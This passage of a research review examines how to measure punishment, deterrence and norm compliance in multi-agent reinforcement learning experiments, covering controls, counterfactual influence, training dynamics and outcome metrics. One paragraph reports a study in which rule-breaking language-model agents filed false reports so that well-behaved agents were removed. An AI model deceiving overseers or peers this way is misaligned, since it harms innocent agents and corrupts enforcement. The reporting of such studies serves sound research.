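The results of Perolat and colleagues and of Hughes and colleagues cannot be compared directly because their experiments differ in group size, regrowth rates and learning algorithm. Separating the effects of the fine and the removal requires four groups that are identical except that one has neither penalty, one has only the fine, one has only the removal, and one has both. Suppose these groups eat 400, 480, 600 and 640 apples per episode, respectively. Removal then adds 200 apples without the fine and 160 with it, while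 the fine adds 80 without removal and 40 with it. Comparing only the first and last groups would show a gain of 240 apples, but not how much each penalty contributed.

Several designs combine fines with removal. The Cleanup beam in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* takes 50 points and removes its target for 25 steps. Vinitsky and colleagues' two-stage beam also mixes fines with time out of play, which matters for their finding that agents converge on one berry colour. If agents in the second most common colour take more hits, they also spend more time frozen and plant less of that colour. The map would then move towards the dominant colour even if no agent had learned to change. Vinitsky and colleagues vary the classifier and the pseudoreward but not the beam, so they do not test this.

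**Random hits** keep the amount of punishment the same but make it independent of the target's conduct. The hits should follow a timetable copied from an ordinary run, because otherwise their number would change as the agents learn. Their targets should be near food, as real targets usually are. A random time-out for an agent in an empty corner would save few apples and make incapacitation look weaker than it is.

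Tang and colleagues came close to this control with their untrained defection detector, which sharply lowered the collective return. But an untrained network may consistently flag the same arbitrary actions, which could teach agents to avoid harmless behaviour. They also do not report matching the number of punishments, so the lower return could partly reflect a different amount of punishment.

Freezing the targets' policies prevents them from learning, so if a group of frozen, greedy harvesters collects more apples as soon as others start hitting them, the gain must come from something other than learned restraint. Tang and colleagues paired their agents with fixed programs, but they did so to see whether the agents would stop punishing those programs.

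Researchers can also freeze the policies at the end of training, disable the beam and run more episodes. Agents that have learned to spare the last apples should continue to do so, at least while they see no sign that the beam is disabled. A group that relied on time-outs would have all its harvesters on the map at once and start depleting the apples. This test needs no new training, but agents may behave oddly just because the map is more crowded than they are used to.

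To delete a hit, researchers need a complete copy of the game just before it, including every agent's memory. They run one copy with the hit and one without. An agent that stays in play changes what everyone else sees and does, so small differences soon spread, and each version needs many runs with different random numbers. Koulouris and Campajola did something similar in a trading experiment, repeating a forced offence with and without the other agent's reaction. But they suppressed a whole reaction over several steps, and the effect of a single hit in a grid world would be much harder to estimate. Neither Perolat and colleagues nor Hughes and colleagues ran this control.

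### Counterfactual influence

Jaques and colleagues developed a similar, single-step measure of how one agent's choice would have changed if another agent had acted differently. They used it as an extra reward to encourage agents to coordinate, but it can also be calculated for hits.

Let $a^k$ be the action of agent *k* and $a^j$ the action of agent *j*. Agent *j* sees $s^j$ and has the memory state $u^j$. Its policy gives a probability for each of its actions, given what *k* did. Replacing *k*'s action with each alternative $\tilde a^k$, and weighting the results by how likely *k* was to choose it, gives *j*'s average behaviour:

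$$p(a^j\mid s^j,u^j)=\sum_{\tilde a^k}p(a^j\mid \tilde a^k,s^j,u^j)\,p(\tilde a^k\mid s^j,u^j)$$

The influence of *k* is the distance between *j*'s behaviour after the actual action and this average, added up over all other agents:

$$c^k=\sum_{j\neq k}D_{KL}\!\left[p(a^j\mid a^k,s^j,u^j)\,\big\|\,p(a^j\mid s^j,u^j)\right]$$

Here $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. Including *j*'s view and memory restricts the comparison to one situation. Averaging over many situations could make a shared cause, such as a ripe apple that both agents see, look like an effect of one agent on the other.

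Suppose *k* hits *j* with a probability of 25%. After a hit, *j* goes on harvesting with a probability of 20%, and otherwise with a probability of 60%. Its average is 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 60% = 50%, and the influence of a hit is

$$0.2\log\frac{0.2}{0.5}+0.8\log\frac{0.8}{0.5}\approx0.19$$

Suppose instead that hits provoke *j*, so that it harvests with probability 80% after a hit and 40% otherwise. The average is again 50% and the influence is again 0.19. The measure gives the size of a change in behaviour but not its direction, so a punishment that backfires can score as highly as one that works. Jaques and colleagues warn that agents may influence one another in non-cooperative ways.

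Removal can produce an even higher influence score. If absence counts as one of *j*'s possible actions and every hit leads to a time-out, *j* is always absent after a hit and absent 25% of the time on average. The influence is then log 4, or about 1.39, seven times as much as in the other two cases, although *j* has made no choice. In Jaques and colleagues' own test of the measure, the score also jumped when one agent opened a box that had trapped the other, which changed what the trapped agent was able to do. A later variant, in *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), measures the effect on another agent's next state instead of its next action, so a time-out would count even more directly.

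An agent can also have high influence without punishing others. In one Cleanup run, an agent trained with the influence reward moved only when it was going after an apple, so other agents could infer from its movement that there was an apple outside their view, and they changed course. A study of punishment would therefore need to calculate influence only for the moments when one agent hits another.

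Even then, the measure covers one or two steps under a fixed policy, while deterrence usually develops over many episodes. It also misses complete deterrence, because agents that never offend are rarely hit. Comparing saved copies of an agent, trained further with and without punishment, captures deterrence better, provided that researchers test the copies in the same situations without hitting them. For example, an agent might pick the last apple in a patch 60% of the time before this training, 20% after training with punishment, and 55% after training without it. Punishment would then account for 35 points of the 40-point drop.

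## How enforcement and compliance change during training

Deterrence takes many episodes to develop because it depends on skills that agents learn one after another. An untrained agent fires at random. It first has to learn to hit a moving target, then to recognise which targets have broken a rule. Until enough agents can do both, offenders are hit barely more often than anyone else and have little reason to comply. Once most agents comply, few offences remain to be punished, so the number of punishments falls.

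A single figure from the end of training hides this sequence. The numbers below describe a hypothetical group at four stages.

| Stage | Offences per episode | Hits on offenders | Hits on others | Hits on offenders per offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing at random | 60 | 3 | 30 | 5% |
| Hardly firing | 60 | 3 | 3 | 5% |
| Enforcing the rule | 60 | 45 | 3 | 75% |
| Complying | 4 | 3 | 3 | 75% |

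The second and fourth stages have the same number of hits. Agents in the second stage have given up firing and offenders offend freely, while offences in the fourth stage are rare because they usually lead to a hit. The number of hits per offence distinguishes the two stages, but it can only be estimated roughly from four offences per episode and can't be calculated for a group with no offences.

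Punishments can be rare for other reasons. Tang and colleagues' agents punish less when their earlier punishments have failed. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents learned rules by watching experienced agents and sustained them as the population changed, without any sanctions. Those experiments covered how agents learn the rules but not what would motivate them to comply.

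### The berry-taboo study

The most detailed record of these stages comes from the foraging game with marks and a poisonous berry, which Köster and colleagues described in their 2020 preprint and more fully in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022).

Eight agents from a population of 12 forage in each 1,000-step episode. The poison takes 100 steps to act, so an agent that eats every five steps will have eaten 20 other berries by then and can hardly tell which berry poisoned it. A fine makes this credit assignment problem easier because it can come soon after the agent eats the berry.

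The study compares three conditions:

1. With *no rules*, no berry is taboo. Agents never become marked, and punishing always loses points.
2. With the *important rule*, an agent that eats the poisonous berry becomes marked, and others gain by punishing it.
3. With the *silly rule*, the poisonous berry is taboo and so is one harmless berry. Both leave the same mark.

Köster and colleagues trained 15 populations in each of the two conditions with taboos and 5 without rules. They treated each population as one data point.

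This environment marks every agent that breaks the rule, so researchers do not have to judge from an agent's behaviour whether it deserved punishment, as they do in most games. A hit on an unmarked agent is misdirected by definition. But the mark shows only that an agent broke the rule, not that it did any damage, so hitting an agent that ate the harmless taboo berry counts as correct.

A rough calculation shows why agents learn to comply only after enforcement begins. If we ignore the poison, eating a 4-point taboo berry loses points on average only when the chance of a 35-point fine is above 4/35, or about 11%. In practice, a lower chance is enough to make skipping the berry worthwhile, because the agent can soon find another. But the rarer the fines are, the more experience the agent needs to connect them with the taboo berry.

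### Six measures over the course of training

Köster and colleagues plotted six measures for each condition throughout training. The table describes their course in the two conditions with taboos.

| Measure | What it tracks | Course |
|---|---|---|
| Hits on unmarked agents | Misdirected punishment | Fell first |
| Hits on marked agents | Enforcement | Rose strongly, then fell |
| Share of time spent marked | Enforcement and compliance together | Fell steadily |
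| Taboo berries eaten | Compliance | Fell at the same time as hits on marked agents |
| Share of time spent poisoned | Compliance with the important rule | Fell below the level without rules |
| Collective return, including fees and fines | Net benefit | Ended above the level without rules |

Without rules, the time agents spent poisoned never fell. Even by the end of training, experiencing the poison was not enough for them to learn to avoid the berry.

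Misdirected punishment fell early in training, but agents could have avoided the 20-point loss for hitting an unmarked agent by firing less, without learning to recognise a mark. Misdirected hits fell fastest in the groups without rules, where there were no marks to recognise. The fall therefore shows that agents had learned whom to punish only when it is combined with the later rise in hits on marked agents.

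The time agents spend marked is also ambiguous, because being hit removes the mark. This time falls if agents offend less, but also if others punish them sooner. Köster and colleagues therefore count the taboo berries eaten, which shows that the agents did offend less. That count could fall because agents have stopped moving around and eat less of everything, but then the collective return would be low.

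The study reports hits on marked agents and taboo berries eaten as separate curves. Dividing hits by berries eaten would give an approximate rate of punishment per offence, but it would understate how reliably agents punish, because an agent that eats three taboo berries before another agent hits it carries only one mark and receives only one penalty.

### How a rule against a harmless berry helped

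Under the second taboo, the silly rule, agents give up points to stop one another from eating good food. Early in training, groups with both rules ate more taboo berries and punished more than groups with only the important rule. Later, both numbers fell faster in the groups with both rules, which ended up eating fewer taboo berries in total and spending less time poisoned.

To test whether this was worth the extra punishment, Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and compared the two conditions' collective returns in each period. Groups with the silly rule had significantly higher returns in the fourth period (*t*(28) = 3.94, *p* = 0.0005), the fifth (*t*(28) = 3.26, *p* = 0.003) and the sixth (*t*(28) = 2.43, *p* = 0.022). The first two differences remain significant after correcting for ten comparisons. The preprint reports the same results but numbers these periods three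 to five.

A comparison restricted to the last period would have shown no significant benefit. Köster and colleagues suggest that by then the losses from continuing to enforce a useless rule may have offset the gain from eating less poison. Agents may also have avoided the poison clumsily, for instance by moving more slowly in general.

The preprint also shows each population separately, revealing relapses that the averages hide. Under the important rule alone, some populations that had learned to punish accurately later went back to hitting unmarked agents often. None of the populations with the silly rule did so. A measurement taken at the end of training could fall during a relapse or just after a recovery.

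The size of the silly rule's benefit depended on the game's settings. Köster and colleagues varied the number of players from 6 to 10, the number of berry types from 16 to 28, and the delay of the poison from 50 to 150 steps. The rule tended to help more as each of these increased. They had predicted this general direction because crowding makes offenders easier to reach and a harder learning problem makes a taboo more valuable. All three effects were statistically significant, but the benefit didn't rise steadily in any of them, and it was largest with the original 8 players. This irregular pattern makes it hard to say how far the finding would carry over to other games.

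### Does more practice in punishing explain the gain?

Köster and colleagues attribute the benefit of a second taboo to extra practice at enforcement. Once an agent has learned to chase and hit marked agents, it can use that skill whatever the target ate, but it has to learn to avoid each taboo berry separately. A second taboo produces more offenders to practise on, so agents become good enforcers earlier. Effective enforcement then makes it easier for everyone to learn which berries to avoid.

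If so, populations that punish more early in training should eat less poison later. The researchers compared punishment in the first 200 million steps with time spent poisoned in the next 200 million. Under the important rule, the correlation was strong (*r* = −0.79, *p* = 0.0004). Under the silly rule, it was weaker and could be due to chance (*r* = −0.39, *p* = 0.15). This may be because all the silly-rule populations punished a lot and were seldom poisoned.

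Such a correlation could have many causes in a group whose members react to one another, so Köster and colleagues also tested agents alone. They saved a copy of each agent at 20 points in training and placed the copy, which no longer learned, in a room containing only a berry or a marked player. They counted the steps until the agent ate the berry or hit the player, up to 30. Agents trained with the silly rule punished the marked player sooner and avoided the poisonous berry more than agents trained with the important rule alone. Again, early readiness to punish was associated with later avoidance of poison (*r* = −0.86 under the important rule and −0.46, with *p* = 0.085, under the silly rule).

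The empty room rules out interference from other agents during the test, but punishment and poison avoidance could still share a common cause. A population that happens to learn quickly would punish well early and avoid poison soon afterwards, even if neither skill helped the other. The test also includes no unmarked player, so an agent that fires at everyone would score as well as one that recognises marks. Only the low number of misdirected hits in the full game suggests that the agents were not firing at everyone. The test does have a proper control for berries, since the researchers also offered four types that were neither poisonous nor taboo.

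The comparison between conditions is stronger evidence. Köster and colleagues added the second, harmless taboo themselves, so the difference in returns is its effect. How it works remains uncertain. Besides giving agents practice, a second taboo reduces the average loss from careless punishment. If 10% of an agent's random hits land on marked targets, it loses 16.5 points per hit on average; if 20% do, it loses 13. Agents might therefore take longer to stop using the beam and have more time to learn what the marks mean. Starting every group with agents that already punish accurately could test the practice explanation. If that explanation is right, the second taboo should then only lower returns.

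Practice at punishing one taboo carries over so easily to the other partly because the environment marks violators of both in the same way, and agents punish them with the same beam. A punisher therefore only has to learn to hit marked agents. Other norms may require a punisher to recognise very different offences. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* investigates whether people who watch others punish some violations learn general rules that they then apply to new ones.

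The larger limit is that Köster and colleagues built in both the rules and the reward for enforcing them. They write, "We have not shown proof that punishment will evolve". Their experiment shows how agents learn to enforce a rule when they are rewarded for doing so, and that more occasions to punish can speed up this learning.

### Why the classifier had to be frozen

In the Classifier Norm Model, agents use a classifier to learn from a public log which behaviour their group punishes. Successful enforcement creates a further problem because the classifier learns from recent punishments, which change as the group begins to comply.

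Vinitsky and colleagues therefore stop training the classifier partway through, after 100 million steps in Allelopathic Harvest and 50 million in the Cleanup variant, according to their appendix. The agents keep learning, so their punishing could still drift away from what the classifier predicts. The classifier's accuracy stayed fairly high for the rest of training, so their punishing drifted little.

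When the researchers let the classifier keep learning in the Cleanup variant, the collective return rose sharply early in training and then quickly fell. They could not establish the cause but offer two possible explanations.

During training, agents stop free-riding faster than they stop punishing. They still try random actions, so they sometimes punish contributors. Once few free-riders are left, these accidental punishments make up most of those logged, and a classifier trained on the log learns to recommend punishing contributors.

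Free-riding can also return through catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it has learned because its recent training data no longer include it. Once free-riding has almost disappeared, the log contains hardly any examples of it. The classifier then stops identifying free-riding as something the group disapproves of, so agents no longer gain by punishing it.

Both explanations are plausible in the hypothetical log of 5,000 opportunities. The best classifier for that log gave contributors a score of 0.38, below the threshold of 0.5. If free-riders fall from 20% to 1% of opportunities and agents keep hitting each group at the same rate, the score for contributors rises to 0.49. Any group of contributors that takes slightly more hits than average, such as those near food, would then cross the threshold. Free-riders' share of all hits also drops from 50% to about 4%,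 so about one of the 32 punished events in each training sample would involve a free-rider, down from 16.

Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by saving some early images of free-riders and contributors and regularly running them through the classifier. If stray hits are the problem, the scores for contributors should rise above 0.5 while those for free-riders stay high. If the classifier is forgetting, the scores for free-riders should fall.

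Freezing the classifier prevents both, but it also fixes the group's standard at an early stage of training. If agents are punishing contributors then, the classifier will keep recommending that punishment, and it cannot adapt if the environment later changes. When to freeze it therefore matters, but the researchers tried only one setting in Allelopathic Harvest and two in the Cleanup variant.

### Testing a quiet group

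When a trained group hardly punishes anyone, researchers can create offences to test it. They copy the group, freeze its policies and replace one member with a scripted offender, a program that breaks the rule on a fixed schedule. In a second set of episodes, the replacement follows similar routes without offending. A group that punishes the offender at 60% of opportunities and the harmless replacement at 5% is still able and ready to enforce its rule, whereas a group that punishes both at 5% is not.

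A group of agents that ignores an offender in a test may never have learned to punish, or it may have forgotten how during a long period of compliance. Repeating the test on copies of the agents saved earlier in training would show which happened. Köster and colleagues similarly tested their agents at 20 points during training.

The scripted offender inserted as a probe should not be able to punish, because its false punishments could distort the count. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) built populations of language-model agents in which half were likely to break the rules, and let all of them report one another. Any report removed its target. They counted accurate and false reports separately, using another language model to judge who had broken a rule. In two of their three environments, the rule-breakers filed so many false reports that well-behaved agents were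 removed nearly as fast as offenders. The judge's verdicts are less certain than a built-in mark. A more expensive judge agreed with them for 81–89% of agents, depending on the environment.

Researchers can test whether compliance depends on the fine by taking a group that now rarely offends, training one copy further with the fine and another without it, and checking whether offences return. In the berry game, the best offence to track is eating the harmless taboo berry, because the fine is the only reason to avoid it. Offences may take a long time to return, since agents that have stopped eating the berry will discover that the fine is gone only if they happen to eat one.

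The two tests are most informative together:

| | Offences return without the fine | Offences stay rare without the fine |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents punish the scripted offender** | Punishment was deterring offences | Agents are ready to punish, but something else keeps offences rare |
| **Agents ignore the scripted offender** | The script may not resemble the offences that agents punish | The group probably does not depend on punishment |

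Agents in a group where offences stay rare may still have become unable to learn from punishment. *Normative Modules* (2024) placed a learner in a farming game among background agents that all harvested and punished according to the same public announcements of which crop to grow. A researcher could place an agent from the low-offence group among similar scripted punishers, have them enforce a new rule, and see whether the agent changes its behaviour.

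## Punishment by victims, by bystanders and by refusing to interact

Even in a group that rarely punishes, offences can stay rare because agents avoid anyone who has offended. The offender loses whatever it would have gained from dealing with them, but nobody fines it or fires at it, so this loss does not appear in a log of punishments.

In direct punishment, the agent harmed by a defection punishes the defector. In third-party punishment, an agent that had no part in the interaction does so. Agents can also exclude a defector by choosing other partners. Victims and bystanders are easy to tell apart in a two-player game, but harder to tell apart in Harvest. An agent that strips a patch there deprives everyone of later apples, so any agent that fires at it is a victim to some degree.

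### Who was wronged, who punished and who knew

Vinitsky and colleagues' log of sanctioning opportunities records the possible punisher and the possible target, but not whom the target had harmed or whether the possible punisher knew about it. Both of these factors can change the apparent sanctioning rates.

Suppose a log contains 100 defections. The victim always knows about the defection and punishes it 40 times. Three bystanders are in range each time, so bystanders have 300 opportunities to punish, and they do so 30 times. Victims therefore punish in 40% of cases and bystanders in 10%, which makes bystanders look indifferent. But if bystanders saw the defection in only 75 of their 300 cases, and all 30 punishments came from those 75, then informed bystanders also punished 40% of the time. The other 225 cases would count as approval in Vinitsky and colleagues' terms, although those bystanders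 didn't know there was anything to punish.

The victim's identity matters because a group that relies on victims to punish defectors protects only those able to punish. A defector could learn to target agents that never punish, and the group's average rate of punishment would not reveal this.

### A Prisoner's Dilemma with punishment and a choice of partner

Nayana Dasgupta and Mirco Musolesi compared these mechanisms in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (journal version 2025). Five agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs. According to the 2023 preprint, two cooperators earn 3 points each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator earns 4 while the cooperator earns 0. Defecting therefore raises an agent's score by 1 point and lowers its partner's by 3, whatever the partner does.

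At the start of an episode, every agent either gets a random partner or chooses one, and the pair plays ten rounds. A chosen agent cannot refuse, so every agent plays at least ten rounds and popular agents play more. Under direct punishment, the two partners decide after each round whether to punish each other. Under third-party punishment, two uninvolved agents are drawn at random, one to decide whether to punish each player. Some groups have both mechanisms, so each player faces two possible punishers.

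Each agent has up to three separate neural networks, which choose a partner, choose between cooperating and defecting, and decide whether to punish. All three use deep Q-learning, in which a network corrects its estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the long-run reward for action *a* in situation *s* after each reward *r*:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here *s′* is the next situation, α is the learning rate and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

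Reputation is a running total that all agents can see. Cooperating adds 1 and defecting subtracts 1. Punishing a defector, which Dasgupta and Musolesi call just punishment, adds 2, and punishing a cooperator (unjust punishment) subtracts 3. An agent that defects and then punishes a defecting partner therefore gains a net 1, the same as an agent that cooperates with a cooperator. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from the total alone, so they also need to log both players' actions.

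An agent loses 10 points when it punishes, and its target loses 3. An agent that punishes a defector gets back 7 points in one version of the game, for a net loss of 3, and 12 in the other, for a net gain of 2. Leaving reputation aside, the target's loss outweighs the 1-point gain from defecting only if defectors' probability of being punished exceeds cooperators' by more than one third. If two agents can punish each player, a difference of more than one sixth per punisher is enough.

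### What the researchers measured and found

Dasgupta and Musolesi studied direct punishment, third-party punishment and the two combined, each with and without a choice of partner. They ran each of these six conditions 20 times, with 2,000 episodes per run. They tracked the share of actions that were cooperative, the share of opportunities to punish that agents took, and the share of punishments that hit defectors. They also measured how often agents chose partners that had cooperated, punished or punished justly in the previous episode, as well as the group's total reward and total reputation.

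When punishing a defector meant a net loss, no group learned to punish and all of them ended in defection. A good reputation and a better choice of partners did not make up for the 3 points lost by punishing. The share of punishments that hit defectors still rose to 100%, because no cooperators were left.

When punishing a defector was profitable, all six conditions led to mostly cooperative groups:

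| Who can punish | Cooperation at the end | Total reward at the end | Unjust punishment at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | Lowest; about 10% still defected when agents chose partners | Highest | Almost none |
| Bystanders | Higher | Lower | Persisted |
| Both | Highest, and reached soonest | Lowest | Persisted |

In groups with direct punishment, agents often punished cooperators for roughly the first 140 episodes. They then learned that punishing defectors was profitable, and had many defectors to practise on. Cooperation rose sharply around episode 350, and by episode 475 these groups punished less than any others. Groups with third-party punishment punished mostly defectors from early on and earned the most until about episode 412. These episode numbers are approximate because each curve is a rolling average over 100 episodes.

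The groups that cooperated most earned least because unjust punishment lowers scores so much. Each unjust punishment reduces the pair's combined score by 13 points, while a switch from cooperation to defection reduces it by only 2. At a cooperation rate *c*, a pair earns 2 + 4*c* points per game on average, or 5.6 at 90% and 5.88 at 97%. One unjust punishment in every 46 games would cancel the difference.

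Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that bystanders kept punishing cooperators because cooperation spread before all the bystanders had seen enough defectors to learn from. The share of punishments that hit defectors fell in these groups, but it also falls when defectors become rarer, even if agents punish defectors and cooperators at the same rates as before. If agents always punish 80% of defectors and 5% of cooperators, that share drops from 94% when half the players defect to 46% when one in twenty does.

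Exploration could also inflate the count. The punishment network takes a random action at least 20% of the time, so if it picks evenly between its two actions, it punishes at random on at least 10% of opportunities. However, the direct groups had the same setting and almost no unjust punishment, which is hard to explain unless the reported figures leave out random actions. Counting punishments with exploration switched off would resolve this uncertainty.

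Two further differences complicate the comparison between victims and bystanders. The network that chooses whether to cooperate received reputations as input in the groups with third-party punishment but not in those with direct punishment alone, because Dasgupta and Musolesi gave each condition the input that worked best. The groups with both mechanisms also had twice as many opportunities to punish, which may explain their speed better than the combination of mechanisms does. A group with two bystanders judging each player would test this. The number of agents seems to matter less, since groups of 5 to 30 behaved similarly.

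When the punishment network received players' reputations as well as their latest actions, defection took over under both direct and third-party punishment. The researchers infer that cooperation benefits when agents punish others' latest actions and ignore their earlier behaviour. Two logs with identical fields for punisher, target and offence could therefore come from groups with opposite outcomes.

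### What avoidance does to the counts

Agents that could choose their partners learned to pick cooperators nearly every time. They did not favour punishers in general, though groups with direct punishment came to favour agents that punished justly. Partner choice made direct punishment work slightly better. Without partner choice, cooperation under direct punishment wavered after episode 750, as free-riding and punishment rose and fell in turn. Under third-party punishment, however, partner choice slightly delayed cooperation.

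None of the eight measures records what an avoided defector loses. Suppose one of the five agents always defects and the other four always cooperate. With random pairing, the defector gets one partner of its own and is, on average, the partner of one other agent, so it plays 20 games per episode. If the others avoid it, it plays only the 10 games with the partner it chose. Its partner punishes it in half of its games or not at all:

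| | Games | Punishments | Points from games | Fines | Defector's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairing, no punishment | 20 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Random pairing, punishment | 20 | 10 | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| Avoidance, punishment | 10 | 5 | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| Avoidance, no punishment | 10 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

If the defector cooperated instead, it would earn about 60 points in every case, so avoidance alone is enough to make defection unprofitable. Where agents also punish, avoidance halves both the number of punishments and the defector's total points. Dividing punishments by opportunities still gives 50%, so that rate doesn't capture the sanction that avoidance imposes by reducing opportunities.

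Avoidance also inflates the share of moves that are cooperative. In a group of four cooperators and one defector, random pairing gives the defector 20 of the group's 100 moves, so 80% of moves are cooperative. Once the others avoid the defector, it makes only 10 of the 100 moves and the figure rises to 90%, although no agent's own cooperation rate has changed. Averaging those individual rates gives 80% in both cases. The same effect could explain part of the extra cooperation that Dasgupta and Musolesi found when they combined direct punishment with partner choice.

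How much an avoided agent learns is also uncertain. A fine lowers the reward for a particular defection, whereas a game that never takes place gives the network that produced the defection no reward to learn from. Yet learning agents can become cooperative without any punishment. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), whose model Dasgupta and Musolesi extended, agents that chose their partners came to cooperate most of the time after about 15,000 episodes, while agents in random pairs quickly learned to defect, although a count of punishments would be zero in both groups.

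To measure exclusion, researchers should log every choice of partner, including who was available and what the chooser knew about them. They can then compare how often agents choose defectors with how often they would do so by chance. Without this baseline, the share of chosen partners that cooperate is hard to interpret, since agents choosing at random would pick a cooperator nine times in ten if one agent in ten defects. In a grid world, the equivalent records are how long each agent spends near others and who moves away.

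A fall in punishment may mean that agents have stopped offending or that others have stopped dealing with offenders. Researchers can tell which by freezing a trained group's policies and pairing its agents at random for some episodes. If defections and punishments both rise sharply, avoidance was keeping defectors from interacting. Measuring how much each mechanism contributes to learning requires four groups, with punishment only, partner choice only, both and neither. Dasgupta and Musolesi ran all but the group with partner choice only. The 2019 experiment can't replace that group, because its reputations and training length were different.

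### Payments belong in the log too

A group can also discourage one kind of behaviour by rewarding another. In *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning*, Yaman, Leibo and colleagues (2022) placed learning agents on a grid, where each repeatedly chose a role. In one game, foragers and hunters obtain food, and hunters obtain more if enough neighbours hunt too. Cleaners remove waste and soldiers prevent theft, but neither role earns anything. Without sanctions, all agents became foragers.

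A table of rules fixes how much an agent in one role takes from or gives to a neighbour in another role. Sanctions only transfer points between agents, so a punisher gains what its target loses. The agents can't refuse to apply the rules. A separate search process makes small changes to the table and keeps those that raise the group's average payoff after subtracting a penalty for each extra rule.

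When the group needed only hunters, this search arrived at either a rule that hunters punish foragers or a rule that foragers reward hunters. Both rules transfer points from a forager to a hunter. A log of punishments alone would show sanctions under the first rule and none under the second, so logs should record who gained and who lost points in each transfer.

In a harsher environment, hunters took 2.28 points from foragers and gave 0.57 to cleaners and 0.42 to soldiers. Once the agents have given up foraging, there are few left to be punished, but the rewards have to continue because cleaning and guarding earn nothing. Punishments would then fall close to zero even though the group still depends on sanctions at every step. The log should also include how many points each agent has available, since an agent without points can't give any, whether or not it approves.

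Yaman and colleagues found that groups with sanctions came closer than any other learning groups to the payoff obtained by optimising everyone's role directly. The search for rules was less reliable in their second game, in which herders share a pasture. When extra rules carried a penalty, only 4 of 30 searches in one of the game's five environments, and 7 of 30 in another, found rules that kept the pasture alive.

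Dasgupta and Musolesi object that compulsory sanctions rule out second-order free-riding and unjust punishment. The number of sanctions is therefore no evidence that agents would choose to punish, and the same is true under Tang and colleagues' fixed rule for punishing.

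## Measures of the group's outcome besides return

Agents that fine, avoid or pay one another benefit their group only if it gathers more food, shares it more evenly or makes its resource last longer. The collective return combines these outcomes and subtracts what the agents lost to fines. Perolat and colleagues' four measures separate some of these effects, and direct counts of the agents' actions separate others.

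### Efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace

Let $r^i_t$ be agent *i*'s reward at step *t*, $R^i$ its return, *N* the number of agents and *T* the number of steps in an episode. Perolat and colleagues define the measures as follows, where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over episodes:

$$\text{Efficiency}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i}R^i\right],\qquad \text{Equality}=1-\frac{\sum_i\sum_j|R^i-R^j|}{2N\sum_i R^i}$$

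$$\text{Sustainability}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_i t^i\right],\qquad \text{Peace}=\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\left[NT-\sum_i\sum_t I^i_t\right]$$

Here $t^i$ is the average step at which agent *i* receives a positive reward, and $I^i_t$ is 1 if the agent is in time-out at step *t* and 0 otherwise.

Efficiency is the collective return per step. Five agents that together earn 600 points in 1,000 steps have an efficiency of 0.6. Perolat and colleagues describe it as an average over players, which would be 120 here, but their formula divides by the number of steps. Figures from two papers are directly comparable only if both use the same divisor. Efficiency doesn't show which agents earned the points or when.

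Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. The coefficient is the sum of the gaps between every pair of agents' returns, divided by *N* times the total return, where *N* is the number of agents. Equality is 1 if every agent earns the same and 1/*N* if one agent earns everything, so the scale starts at 0.2 for five agents and at 0.5 for two. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) uses *N* − 1 instead of *N*, which makes the scale start at 0. Two agents with returns of 30 and 10 score 0.75 with *N* and 0.5 with *N* − 1.

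Equality also does not measure how much the agents collect in total. Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents in Harvest. The selfish pair left almost no apples on the map by the end of the episode and had an equality score of 0.99. Agents trained to value each other's rewards harvested steadily and collected nearly 50% more, but had a lower equality score of 0.96.

Sustainability measures when agents harvest, regardless of how much. Steady harvesting over 1,000 steps gives a value of about 500, and stripping the map within 200 steps gives about 100 or less. An agent that eats a single apple at step 900 has the same weight as one that eats 200 apples. In the Gathering results of *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, a simple learning program had the highest sustainability, 508, but an efficiency of only 0.77. The best program written by a language model had a sustainability of 503 and an efficiency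 of 4.59. Values above 500 can also come from a late start, as in Cleanup, where no apples grow until somebody has cleaned the river. The number of apples left at the end of the episode is a useful additional measure.

Peace is the average number of agents in play. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (Caftory, Zemach and colleagues, 2026) divides it by *N*, the number of agents, so 11 active agents out of 12 score 0.92 instead of 11. If every hit removes its target for 25 steps, the number of hits can be calculated from peace. Twelve agents with a peace of 11 over 1,000 steps have lost 1,000 agent-steps, which corresponds to 40 hits. But peace doesn't measure fines. Under a beam that only fines, five agents could fine one another 100 times and destroy 5,100 points, and their peace would still be 5, the highest possible value.

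Calculating peace separately for each type of agent gives some idea of who is being targeted. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) trained ten agents in Harvest, five of which earned 0.5 points per apple and five 1.5. In one condition, an internal penalty discouraged differences in reward. Both types hit others equally often, but the high earners spent more time removed from the game. Demir and colleagues conclude that the low earners were targeting the high earners to close the gap in reward. This is plausible, but the high earners may also have been hitting one another, perhaps because they spent more time near apples. Counting the hits for each pairing of types, and dividing by the opportunities to hit, would settle the question.

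### Counting cooperation directly

None of the four measures shows whether an agent contributed. In Cleanup, Hughes and colleagues therefore count the waste cells that agents clean, which measures what the group achieved. Wei and colleagues count the steps on which agents fire the cleaning beam, which measures how much time the agents gave up. The two counts differ when an agent fires at clean water, or when the beam fails, as it did half the time in a harder version of Wei and colleagues' game.

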